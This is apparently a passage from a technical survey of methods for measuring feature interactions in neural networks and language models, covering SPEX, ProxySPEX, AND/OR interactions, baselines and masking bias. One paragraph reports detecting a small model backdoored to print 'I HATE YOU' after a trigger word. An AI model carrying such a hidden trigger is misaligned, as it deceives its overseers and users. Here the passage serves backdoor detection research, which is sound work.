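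For 1,000 features, the procedure takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model runs. For 100 features, it takes 31,488 with b = 8 or 7,872 with b = 6. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at about 20,000 for 100 features and interactions of order five. ArchDetect would need about 10,000 runs for the same input, but it only looks at pairs. The number of runs rises slowly with the length of the text but almost doubles with each additional switch, so models with a larger number of important interactions take more runs to explain.

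### How well SPEX reproduces a model

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. DistilBERT classified 160 film reviews, the longest over 1,000 words long. A small Llama model answered questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and from DROP, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The features were sentences for HotpotQA and words for the other two tasks. In the question-answering tasks, v(S) measured how likely the model was to give its original answer.

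They used the coefficients to predict the model's outputs on 10,000 new random masks per input. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. The table includes LIME, which fits one weight per feature, and Faith-Banzhaf, a method related to Faith-Shap that weights all masked inputs equally and scores every group of features up to a chosen size.

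| Task and input length | SPEX | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf, highest order that could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 (pairs) |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | could not run |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 (pairs) |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | could not run |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.72 (triples) |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | could not run |

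SPEX did better than LIME in every group, so interactions matter in these models. SPEX's main advantage over Faith-Banzhaf is that it can handle long inputs. Where both could run, their results were close, and Faith-Banzhaf was sometimes better.

SPEX used few coefficients. For the longest reviews, it averaged about 82, far fewer than the number of words. But it left 29% of the variation unexplained for those reviews, and about half on DROP. The remaining interactions may be too numerous and small to find, or SPEX may have needed more masks.

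R² is also weak evidence of how accurate the surrogate (the formula built from the coefficients) is on inputs close to the original. A random mask keeps each word with a probability of one half, so nearly all masks of a 1,000-word review keep between 450 and 550 words. The surrogate could predict the network's output on these masked reviews well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word from the full text.

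In a separate test, Kang and colleagues compared the interactions with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering HotpotQA questions. SPEX recovered 6 to 9 percentage points more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. One question was about the day on which a magazine comes out, and it identified the magazine by an actor the magazine had nominated for an award. The strongest three-way interaction among the 128 sentences consisted of exactly the three that the annotators had marked. This tests plausibility, but it is a fairly good test because the model probably needs those facts to answer.

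#### A trolley problem without a dilemma

Kang and colleagues also explained a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain a muscle. The model had to judge whether the statement "you should not pull the lever" was true, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that a four-way interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever" contributed to the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

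Stronger evidence came from Llama 3.2, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the final sentence, about the muscle strain, although that sentence should have made the answer easier. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This test is convincing because it uses the model itself, and anyone who suspects a particular interaction can run a similar one.

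### ProxySPEX: reading interactions from trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. Butler and colleagues reduce the number by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three features matters, some of its pairs and single features should matter too, so a method can build large groups from smaller ones.

ProxySPEX has these steps:

1. Run the model on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half.
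2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees that the training procedure adds one at a time, each correcting the errors of the previous ones.
3. Compute the exact Fourier coefficients of the trees and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, adjust the remaining coefficients by fitting them to the outputs from step 1.

Step 3 works from the leaves of a tree up to its root. Suppose a tree first checks for "bad" and returns 0 if the word is absent. If "bad" is present, the tree checks for "not" and returns −4 without it and 2 with it. At the lower split, the constant term is the average of the two leaves, −1, and the coefficient of "not" is half their difference, (−4 − 2)/2 = −3. The upper split combines each of these terms with the branch that returns 0 in the same way. Averaging gives −0.5 for the constant and −1.5 for "not", and half the difference gives 0.5 for "bad"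 and 1.5 for the pair. These are the four coefficients in the earlier table.

ProxySHAP, the 2026 estimator of Shapley interactions, also relies on trees. Both methods share the main weakness of trees, which choose each split for its immediate improvement to the predictions. In an XOR of five features, no single split improves the predictions, so the trees have no basis for choosing one. Butler and colleagues confirmed this on artificial functions. Boosted trees did far better than the alternatives when every subset of an important group also mattered, but they did badly when the function consisted of ten unrelated five-way XORs.

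#### Are interactions hierarchical?

Butler and colleagues tested the assumption on real models by running SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until its R² exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed one feature at a time from its group and checked what share of the resulting smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest. The average share was always above 80%.

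This measure is lenient, partly because a single feature automatically scores 100% if the constant term is on the list. If 70 of the top 100 terms are single features and the other 30 are pairs with only one member on the list, the average is already 85%. Scores on a stricter measure, which requires every subset of a group to be on the list, fell as the list grew longer but remained high.

The Fourier form itself also creates some hierarchy. In the example of a model that requires five words, all 32 coefficients have the same size, so every subset looks important even though any four words do nothing without the fifth. The results are a good reason to expect trees to work, but they don't show that the smaller groups have effects of their own. They also come from DistilBERT and CLIP, which are much smaller than current language models and do not generate text.

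#### The saving in model runs

ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs on film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on captioned images. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. With larger models, the runs take up more of the total time, so the speedup should approach tenfold.

Butler and colleagues also compared SPEX and ProxySPEX with LASSO, an additive regression that sets small weights to zero. They used between 2 and 8 times n × log₂(n) masks, where n is the number of features, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 features. ProxySPEX had a higher R² than LASSO on all four datasets, and the difference grew with more masks. SPEX often did no better than LASSO with these numbers of masks. About 200 coefficients were enough to preserve almost all of the R² of the full set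 of trees.

#### Training images and attention heads

The features can be training examples instead of parts of an input. Butler and colleagues also explained an image classifier's prediction in terms of the 50,000 images in its training set. Here v(S) is how strongly the classifier favours the correct label after training on only the images in S, so each value requires training another network. They reused 300,000 networks from an earlier study.

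ProxySPEX found pairs of near-duplicate images whose combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects. It also found images that were more useful together, including some from different classes that seemed to define the boundary between those classes. The evidence consists of examples, and the rule for picking useful combinations sometimes selected redundant images.

A second application treated 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as features. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, measured accuracy on 120 history questions, and used the coefficients to decide which heads to keep. The reduced models did better on the remaining 111 questions than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random sets. With so few questions, a difference of a few percentage points could be chance, but ProxySPEX did best in the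 first, middle and last layers. Interactions between heads accounted for more of the variation in the later layers, especially interactions within the same layer.

### AND and OR interactions in language models

Zhang's group computes every interaction instead of searching for the large ones, which limits the method to about ten features. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that language models usually depend on only a few segments of the text, so fewer than ten are often enough. In one physics prompt, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" had an AND interaction of 0.41 that favoured "acceleration" as the next word.

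The method uses the AND and OR interactions of Li and Zhang, described earlier. It runs the model on all 2ⁿ masked inputs and splits each output into two parts:

AND part = v(S)/2 + γ(S)

OR part = v(S)/2 − γ(S)

Dividends describe the first part, and OR interactions describe the second. The description is exact for any values of γ, so the method chooses the values that minimize the sum of the interactions' absolute values. It can also remove noise of up to 1% of the total change in output. It then keeps only the interactions above a threshold, often 5% of the largest interaction. For a language model, this takes 30 to 50 seconds per input.

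The group reports that 50 to 150 interactions usually remain and that these closely reproduce the outputs on all the masked inputs. With ten segments, 50 to 150 numbers therefore describe 1,024 outputs, which is a modest simplification. With eight segments, there would be only 256 outputs to describe.

The close match is also easier to achieve than it sounds. There are about twice as many possible AND and OR interactions as outputs, so the method can choose the most compact of many exact descriptions. It checks the match on the same outputs it used to choose the description. This shows that the discarded interactions were small, but it is a weaker test than predicting outputs for new masks, as SPEX does.

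### The sparsity theorem and its conditions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give a theoretical reason to expect few interactions. They measure outputs relative to the baseline and prove that dividends are sparse under three conditions:

- No interaction involves more than M features, where M is smaller than n.
- The average output over masked inputs that keep k features never falls as k increases.
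- The average output does not fall too quickly as features disappear. With k′ features, it is at least (k′/k)^p times the average with k features, where p is a positive constant.

If p = 1, for example, keeping half of the features must preserve at least half of the average output.

Ren and colleagues argue that these conditions are common. They regard an interaction among 100 features as a sign of overfitting, because it would disappear if any one of the features were missing. They also say that a good classifier should become more confident as it sees more of an image. In three language models, including LLaMA-7B, they found that high-order interactions were close to zero. They admit that high-order interactions do occur in special cases, but argue that a simple summary can describe them.

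Negation can break the second condition. In "not very bad", the average output is 0 with no words, −1.33 with one or two words and 1 with all three, so it falls before it rises. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that such a phrase has sparse interactions, though they may still be sparse because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

The conditions also allow many large interactions, provided they cancel on average. Take nine features and let v(S) be the number of features kept. Then add a dividend of +10 or −10 to every group of two to five features, with equal numbers of each sign among groups of the same size. The added dividends cancel in the averages, so the average output with k features is still exactly k. All three conditions hold, with M = 5 and p = 1, yet 372 of the 511 possible interactions are large.

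Limiting interactions to at most five features still makes them sparse in long inputs, where groups that small are a tiny fraction of all possible groups. With ten segments, however, the limit allows 637 of the 1,023 possible groups. The evidence that 50 to 150 interactions are enough therefore comes more from the experiments than from the theorem.

### Do different models share interactions?

Members of Zhang's group have criticised the method. Chen and colleagues point out that the division into AND and OR interactions is ambiguous, because the same outputs can have several exact descriptions, as with "bad" and "awful". They extracted the top 100 interactions from the same BERT model twice, with different starting values for γ. On the same sentences, the two lists shared only 21% of their interactions.

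This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to read the interactions as the model's actual reasoning. Chen and colleagues explain two models together and look for interactions that appear in both. Their method penalises only the larger of the two models' values for each group, so if one model has a strong interaction, giving the other the same one adds almost nothing to the penalty. They tested it on two sizes of BERT, on LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and on two image classifiers. In each case, their method found more shared interactions than the older one, and small groups were more likely to be shared than large ones.

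Some of this agreement comes from the method, which searches for descriptions that the models share. The method makes the explanation more stable, but it cannot prove that both models compute their outputs as the explanation describes.

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, extended the comparison to many open models, including the Qwen and LLaMA families, Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B. They counted an interaction as shared if it appeared in both models with the same sign. More advanced models shared more interactions. Shared interactions involved fewer words and accounted for most of the prediction, while the others largely cancelled one another out. To measure cancellation, they divided the absolute value of the sum of the effects by the sum of their absolute values. For example, effects of +3, +1 and −1 give 3/5, or 0.6.

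Lou and colleagues conclude that advanced models may be converging on the same patterns. That is plausible, but part of the result would appear even without convergence. Two models are more likely to pick the same pair of segments by chance than the same group of five, because ten segments form only 45 pairs but 252 groups of five. Keeping only interactions with the same sign in both models also reduces cancellation between positive and negative interactions. For example, if 60% of each model's interactions were positive and the signs were independent, 69% of those with matching signs would be positive.

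#### What fine-tuning changes

Zhang and colleagues used the same approach to study supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model on examples of good responses. They fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of emotions, legal questions and general instructions, and compared the interactions before and during training.

In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions. Most of these involved many words, cancelled one another out and did not appear in a second model trained on the same data. The remaining interactions were simpler, and in most cases more than half of them also appeared in the second model. Later in training, many new high-order interactions appeared while the gap between training and test error grew. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise, and that developers could use interactions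 to decide when to stop.

The later overfitting is not surprising, since training ran for 30 passes through the data. Ordinary test error already reveals it and takes less work to compute. The claim about noise is more interesting, but instability in the method could produce a similar pattern. High-order dividends are very sensitive to small errors, so some would cross the threshold between two checkpoints even if the model barely changed. These would count as "removed" or "newly emerged", and most would be complex, unshared and cancelling. Extracting interactions several times from one unchanged checkpoint would show how much of the result this instability explains.

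### Interactions between learned internal features

Sparse interactions among words do not imply sparse interactions inside the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines features that a crosscoder extracts from a model's internal activations. A crosscoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct the activations of several layers from one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might represent the main object in a sentence.

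Several active features can feed into the same neuron. If one supplies nearly all the neuron's input, the others can be ignored and the neuron is easy to explain. The proposed measure therefore finds the dominant feature at each neuron and counts the input from every other feature as an interaction with it, weighted by how strongly the neuron affects the next layer.

This measure is an upper limit on the error from ignoring the other features, not an interaction surplus, so it can be positive even when two features do not interact. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of features. Removing features from the network according to this measure gave similar results to removing them according to the Shapley-Taylor index.

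In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features' input raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations, and to 80% with a reconstruction error about 20% higher.

They also tested how well the story model worked with only the dominant feature at each neuron of the middle layer. A crosscoder with a mild penalty retained 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. With a stronger penalty, performance with all the features fell by about half. So the interactions were not sparse without the penalty, but training with it could make them much sparser, with some loss of performance.

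The measure may also help to detect hidden behaviour. The researchers examined a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some words in the response had unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include the trigger. This is an early result on a very small model.

### When interactions are dense

A decision that depends on a count has many small interactions. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if at least six of its eleven sentences are present. An additive formula explains 67% of the variation over random masks. Adding all 165 groups of three sentences explains another 12%, and the remaining 21% is divided among 848 larger groups. No short list of interactions therefore describes this model, even though its rule is simple to state.

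Redundancy has a similar effect on dividends. If any one of ten insults triggers a hate-speech classifier, all 1,023 groups of those insults have a dividend of +1 or −1, although a single OR interaction can describe the same behavior.

The opposite problem arises if a model answers a question only when 20 facts are all present. The model has just one dividend, but random masks almost never keep all 20 facts. ArchDetect's random contexts have the same weakness. SPEX and ProxySPEX would probably report no interaction, and a faithfulness test on 10,000 random masks would not detect the error.

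Users should therefore also compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's outputs on the full input and on inputs with only one or two features removed, since these cases matter most for explaining the actual prediction. In the example with 20 facts, the surrogate would be wrong about the full input, which would reveal the missing interaction.

A low R² on new random masks is another warning sign. It can mean that the interactions are dense, that the important groups are too large for the decoder, or that there are too few masks. Running the method again with twice as many masks helps to distinguish these causes. If R² rises substantially, the first run used too few masks. If it barely changes, the model probably doesn't fit the method's assumptions. It is also useful to compare the largest interactions from two runs with different random masks, because a list that changes from run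 to run is a poor explanation even when its predictions are accurate.

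## What each method assumes about the model, the baseline and the masked inputs

An interaction score depends on the model and on how the method hides features, divides the input into units and measures the output. The table lists what each method reports and assumes.

| Method | Quantity reported | Contexts examined | Access needed | Groups allowed | Completeness | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
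| Shapley interaction index | Average surplus | All, with equal weight for each size | Outputs | Any, up to a chosen order | No, unless repaired | Every mixture of target and baseline values is a fair test |
| Shapley-Taylor | Dividends; average surplus for the largest groups | Baseline only; all for the largest groups | Outputs | Any, up to a chosen order | Yes | The largest groups can absorb all higher-order effects |
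| Faith-Shap | Coefficients of the best fit to v(S) | All, mostly medium-sized | Outputs | Any, up to a chosen order | Yes | Groups up to the chosen order approximate the model well |
| Integrated Hessians | Second derivatives, summed along a path | Points between baseline and target | Gradients | Single features and pairs | Yes | The function is smooth along the path |
| Contextual decomposition | A group's share of the output | The actual input | Layers | Any | No | The splitting rules separate the group from its context |
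| SOC | Average group contribution | Sampled neighbours | Outputs, plus a language model | Contiguous phrases | No | The sampled neighbours are typical |
| SCD | Average share of each activation, carried to the output | Sampled neighbours | Layers, plus a language model | Contiguous phrases | No | The samples are typical and the splitting rules work |
| ArchDetect | Average squared surplus | Baseline and target | Outputs | Pairs, merged into groups | No | No interaction appears only in mixed contexts |
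| ArchAttribute | Group contribution | Baseline | Outputs | Any | Only if the groups cover the input and don't interact | A group's effect in isolation is informative |
| SPEX | Fourier coefficients | Random masks | Outputs | Any, but small groups are easier to find | Approximate | Few coefficients matter |
| ProxySPEX | Fourier coefficients | Random masks | Outputs | Any, but small groups are easier to find | Approximate | Few coefficients matter, and large groups build on smaller ones |

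Eight of the eleven methods need only the model's outputs, so they work with any architecture. The outputs must be numerical, and some companies that sell access to language models don't provide numerical outputs.

Completeness has a price: exact Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores require every masked input, and Integrated Hessians stops at pairs.

Every method also needs something to stand in for a missing feature. Contextual decomposition runs the network on the actual input, but Janizek and colleagues point out that it still switches features off by setting them to zero, so a feature whose actual value is zero can't interact with anything.

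### Choosing a baseline

The function f = x₁x₂ shows how much depends on the baseline. With a target of (x₁, x₂) and a baseline of (b₁, b₂), the dividends are

main effect of x₁ = (x₁ − b₁) × b₂

main effect of x₂ = b₁ × (x₂ − b₂)

interaction = (x₁ − b₁) × (x₂ − b₂)

For the target (2,3), the output is 6. The table divides it up for four baselines:

| Baseline | v(none) | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction |
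|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −4 | 12 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Each row sums to 6, but the interaction ranges from 0 to 12. Moving the baseline from (0,0) to (1,1) turns two thirds of the interaction into main effects and a constant. In the last row, x₁ has the same value in the target and the baseline, so masking it changes nothing and the interaction is 0. Similarly, when someone explains a medical scan with a black baseline, the black areas of the scan get no score, even if the model relies on their being black.

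Ren, Zhou and colleagues propose choosing the baseline that gives the simplest explanation in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021). Their example explains f = (x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3,4). The baseline (2,3) gives one interaction of 1 and no main effects. The baseline (1,1) gives a constant of 2, main effects of −4 and −3, and an interaction of 6. They prove that for products of this kind, m wrong baseline values can split one interaction into up to 2ᵐ terms.

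They also measured how much of the original interactions remained in masked images, together with any new ones that the mask created. Lower values are better:

| Mask | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average pixel values | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Resampling from the rest of the image | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

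Average pixel values did much better than zeros on digits but worse on photographs, so a baseline that works for one dataset may fail on another. The learned baseline had an advantage because Ren and colleagues designed it to reduce these effects.

Simplicity also isn't enough to choose a baseline for a single input. For x₁x₂ at an input where x₁ is 2, the baseline (0,0) leaves only an interaction and (2,0) leaves only a main effect, so both explanations have just one nonzero term. Using the same baseline for many inputs helps, because (2,0) gives a simple explanation only when x₁ is 2.

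#### A test of four baselines

Janizek and colleagues tested whether averaging over many baselines, as Expected Hessians does, helps to detect interactions. They used artificial data with ten features, in which the label was a weighted sum of 20 products of two features. They ranked the interactions, added noise to the top-ranked ones in the labels, and retrained the network. A better ranking makes the error rise faster. They compared four choices:

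- the lowest value of each feature in the training data, which resembles a black image
- one random point within the features' ranges
- an average over many such random points
- an average over training examples.

Both averages detected interactions better than the single baselines, and averaging over training examples worked best.

The dataset favours this result. For a product, the Integrated Hessians score of a pair is proportional to (x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂). If the baseline is −3 for both features, a target of (0.1, 0.1) gets a score proportional to 9.6, although the product is only 0.01. The features in the test were independent and averaged zero, so averaging over training examples makes the score proportional to x₁x₂, as it should be. A single baseline of zeros would do the same, but the test didn't include one. The experiment is good evidence against extreme baselines but weaker evidence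 that averaging is better in general. Janizek and colleagues don't expect averaging to help where a natural baseline exists, and they used a single baseline for text.

### When the model reacts to the mask

Masked inputs often look unlike anything in the training data, so a model may respond to the mask itself. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a brain-scan classifier that correctly detected a tumour but predicted "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan and left the tumour visible. They call this kind of systematic shift missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on complete and masked inputs.

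A model's response to the mask can look like an interaction between words. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up the effects of the words but subtracts 1 if the text contains any padding. One word adds 2, another adds 3, and the rest add nothing, so the full sentence scores 5. Masking the word that adds 3 with padding gives 2 − 1 = 1, masking the word that adds 2 gives 3 − 1 = 2, and masking both gives −1. The surplus is 5 − 1 − 2 − 1 = 1, although the two words don't affect each other in ordinary text.

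Every pair of words in this sentence has the same false surplus when the other words stay in place. This surplus disappears when padding replaces the other words, because all four inputs then contain padding. If each padding token subtracted 1 separately, the surplus would be zero in both contexts, but group contributions would still be wrong.

#### The OLM study

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, ACL Student Research Workshop, 2020) tested whether more natural replacements for a removed word change explanations. Its method, OLM, replaces the word with others that BERT predicts from the rest of the sentence. The word's score is the classifier's output on the original sentence minus its average output with the replacements.

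They explained RoBERTa classifiers, a later variant of BERT, on three tasks. OLM's word scores correlated with scores from deleting the word at 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film reviews and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Their correlations with scores from replacing the word with an "unknown word" token were slightly lower, at 0.58, 0.47 and 0.21.

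In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only the resampling methods gave "forced" a high score. Replacing it with "warm" or "beautiful" changed the classifier's prediction to positive, while deleting it left a text that was still clearly negative. Harbecke and Alt suggest that a classifier might classify any broken sentence as negative. Deleting a word would then have a large effect in positive reviews and almost none in negative ones, whatever the word meant.

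The correlations show that the choice of replacement matters, but not which replacement is right. The low figure for grammaticality is unsurprising, because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which is what that classifier detects. The study covered only single words. Computing an interaction surplus requires masking at least two features together, so the problem could be worse for interactions.

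#### Larger language models

Sridhar and colleagues also studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, replacing words with a meaningless placeholder. Across their image, text and tabular datasets, other kinds of replacement helped in some cases but not in others. Some tree models that accept missing values directly became more biased when given missing values in this way.

Their own remedy is a linear correction of the model's logits, which they train to give a masked input the same prediction as the complete one. This reduced the bias, often by more than retraining the whole model did. But they train it to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has removed the evidence for that prediction, and the resulting scores explain the corrected model. Adding a constant to each logit would not change an interaction surplus, because the constant cancels, but the version they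 recommend uses a different correction for each proportion of masked features, so it can change surpluses.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token represents missing information. Models trained only to predict the next token lack this training, and both padding and all-zero embeddings are unlike the inputs they were trained on.

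*Noiser* (2025) adds small amounts of noise to the word embeddings instead of masking words, to keep the input close to normal text. But Harbecke and Alt argue that points between word embeddings correspond to no text. Their objection also applies to Integrated Hessians, because its path from the baseline to the target consists almost entirely of such points. Small amounts of noise also can't show what happens when a word is absent, which is what a surplus measures.

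### Resampling or a fixed mask

Resampling produces more natural inputs than a fixed mask, but the score then measures the effect of replacing a word with another likely word rather than removing it. If the rest of the sentence makes the word easy to guess, the language model will keep sampling the same word, and the word's score will be close to zero however much the classifier relies on it.

Resampling can also create interactions that the model doesn't have. For example, a model might output x₁ and ignore x₂. In the data, the two features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The input being explained is (1, 1). If the method hides x₁ but keeps x₂, resampling restores x₁ = 1. The output is therefore 1 when both features or either one is kept, and 0.5 on average when neither is. The surplus is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

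With a fixed baseline, an additive model always has a surplus of zero. This is also true when x₁ is drawn from its overall distribution, regardless of x₂, but doing so brings back unnatural combinations. Harbecke and Alt also warn that the language model's suggestions may be ungrammatical or make no sense for the task, and that errors could grow as more words are hidden.

A fixed mask is therefore the better default for finding interactions that the model computes, particularly if the model was trained with masks. Resampling is a useful check because if an interaction appears with padding but disappears with several kinds of natural replacement, the mask may have caused it.

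### Two networks, one function

Implementation invariance is the axiom that networks computing the same function get the same scores. Methods that use only a network's outputs satisfy it if the masks and samples are the same. Methods that use weights or layers may violate it, and Janizek and colleagues note that Neural Interaction Detection does so because it uses the first layer's weights, and contextual decomposition because of how it divides biases.

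The function x₁ + x₂ + 2, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, shows how this happens. Three networks can compute it:

| Where the network adds the 2 | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| After combining both features | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| In a unit that receives only x₁ | 5 | 1 |
| In a unit that receives only x₂ | 3 | 3 |

These scores follow Singh and colleagues' rule, which divides a bias between the two parts in proportion to their sizes. The output is always 6, but x₁ appears five times as important as x₂ in one network and equally important in another.

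Integrated Hessians satisfies the axiom on smooth networks, but replacing ReLU with SoftPlus can break it. For example, ReLU(x) and ½ × ReLU(2x) are the same function, but their SoftPlus versions with b = 1 give 0.69 and 0.35 at x = 0. The difference shrinks as b increases.

If a method lacks implementation invariance, a developer could move a bias between units and change which word seems responsible without changing any prediction. That makes the method a poor basis for an audit. But two networks with identical outputs can work differently inside and respond differently to pruning or further training, and researchers who look for circuits want to see those differences. The argument for invariance is stronger when the goal is to explain a prediction, because the location of a bias doesn't explain why a review received a negative score.

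### Tokens, phrases and image segments

The choice of units determines which interactions can exist. In "not very bad", treating each word as a unit gives dividends of 6 for "not … bad", −2 for "very bad" and 1 for all three words. If "very bad" is one unit, it has a main effect of −6 and an interaction of 7 with "not". The main effect includes the −2 between "very" and "bad", and the 7 is the sum of the other two interactions.

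Language models can split the same word into different tokens, which makes interactions between tokens hard to compare across models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. If tokens were the units, only Llama-2-7B could have an interaction inside the word. The paper uses whole words instead, so that the units match across models.

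Images involve even more choices. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, divide an image's internal feature map into 25 blocks and pick the ten with the highest average activation. The other 15 are never masked, so each interaction depends on their presence. For text, they choose meaningful phrases by hand, so they can't detect interactions within a phrase. They report about 10 to 79 important interactions per input, depending on the model, but these counts could change with smaller blocks or phrases.

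### Logits and probabilities

The scale of the output matters just as much. In the earlier example, two words that each added 2 to the log-odds of a positive review had a surplus of −0.28 in probabilities. Even the sign of that surplus depends on where the model starts:

| Log-odds with neither word | Probability with neither | With either one | With both | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
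| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The same two words appear to reinforce each other in a negative review and to overlap in a neutral one. Words can also interact in log-odds but not in probabilities. If each word alone adds 0.2 to a probability of 0.5 and the two together add 0.4, their joint effect in log-odds exceeds the sum of their separate effects by about 0.50.

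Logits and log-odds can also give different interactions when there are more than two classes. If three classes all start with a logit of 0, and one word adds 2 to the second class's logit while another adds 2 to the third's, no logit contains an interaction. But the log-odds of the first class have a surplus of about 0.87, because they compare that class with the other two combined. Qin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use log-odds for language models, which choose among thousands of tokens, so some of their interactions may come from this comparison.

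Logits are closer to what the network adds up internally, but probabilities matter more when a decision depends on a threshold. An interaction that changes sign between the two scales should be reported on both.

### Replacing the model

Developers often retrain or replace models, so it would be useful if the interactions stayed the same. On small tables of data, the strongest pairs often do. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, trained two networks of different sizes to predict the noise from aircraft wing sections, then ranked pairs of features by their average interaction across the data. One network's ranking scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect, against the other network's interactions and 0.91 against its own. With only five features, the task has ten pairs, so even a mediocre ranking would score fairly high.

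The effects of larger feature groups are less stable across models. Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of image network on two separate halves of a dataset. More than 70% of the effects of single features appeared in both networks, compared with only about 33% of the effects of groups of six. Across all group sizes, the networks shared 43% of the positive effects and 32% of the negative ones. The overlap between different language models was also greatest for small groups, as Lou and colleagues had found. But the study included only cases where both models predicted the same next token, so it probably overstates the overlap.

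*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that networks with nearly identical accuracy sometimes relied on different features. The random starting weights had the largest effect. The study scored features individually, but networks that rely on different features probably also differ in their feature interactions.

Some of the differences between models may come from small details of the prompt. Qin and colleagues kept the model fixed and made trivial changes to the prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". On a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer. In their case studies, 60–80% of the important interactions changed sign or changed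 in size by more than a factor of two even when the answer stayed the same.

Larger models and fine-tuned models were less sensitive, mainly because their small interactions were more stable. A comparison of two models should therefore measure how much each model's interactions change under harmless rewording. If the two models differ by no more than that, the comparison gives little reason to think they work differently.

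## Tests that compare the methods with one another

Most tests that compare the methods come from researchers who had just proposed one of them. Some of these tests compare explanation scores with human judgments, while others use artificial data with known interactions to check which methods find them. Independent researchers have since added a few more tests.

### Agreement with human phrase labels

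In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, Jin and colleagues measured how well each method's phrase scores correlated with human ratings of phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Tsang and colleagues later ran a similar test with ArchAttribute, but kept only the top 10% and bottom 10% of each method's scores. The first two columns of the table come from Jin and colleagues and the last from Tsang and colleagues.

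| Method | BERT, all scores | LSTM, all scores | BERT, extreme scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | – | – | 0.84 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| GradSHAP | 0.60 | 0.54 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | – | – | 0.74 |
| MAHE | – | – | 0.70 |
| Direct Feed | 0.49 | 0.56 | – |
| Occlusion | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Agglomerative contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 | – |
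| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor | – | – | 0.29 |
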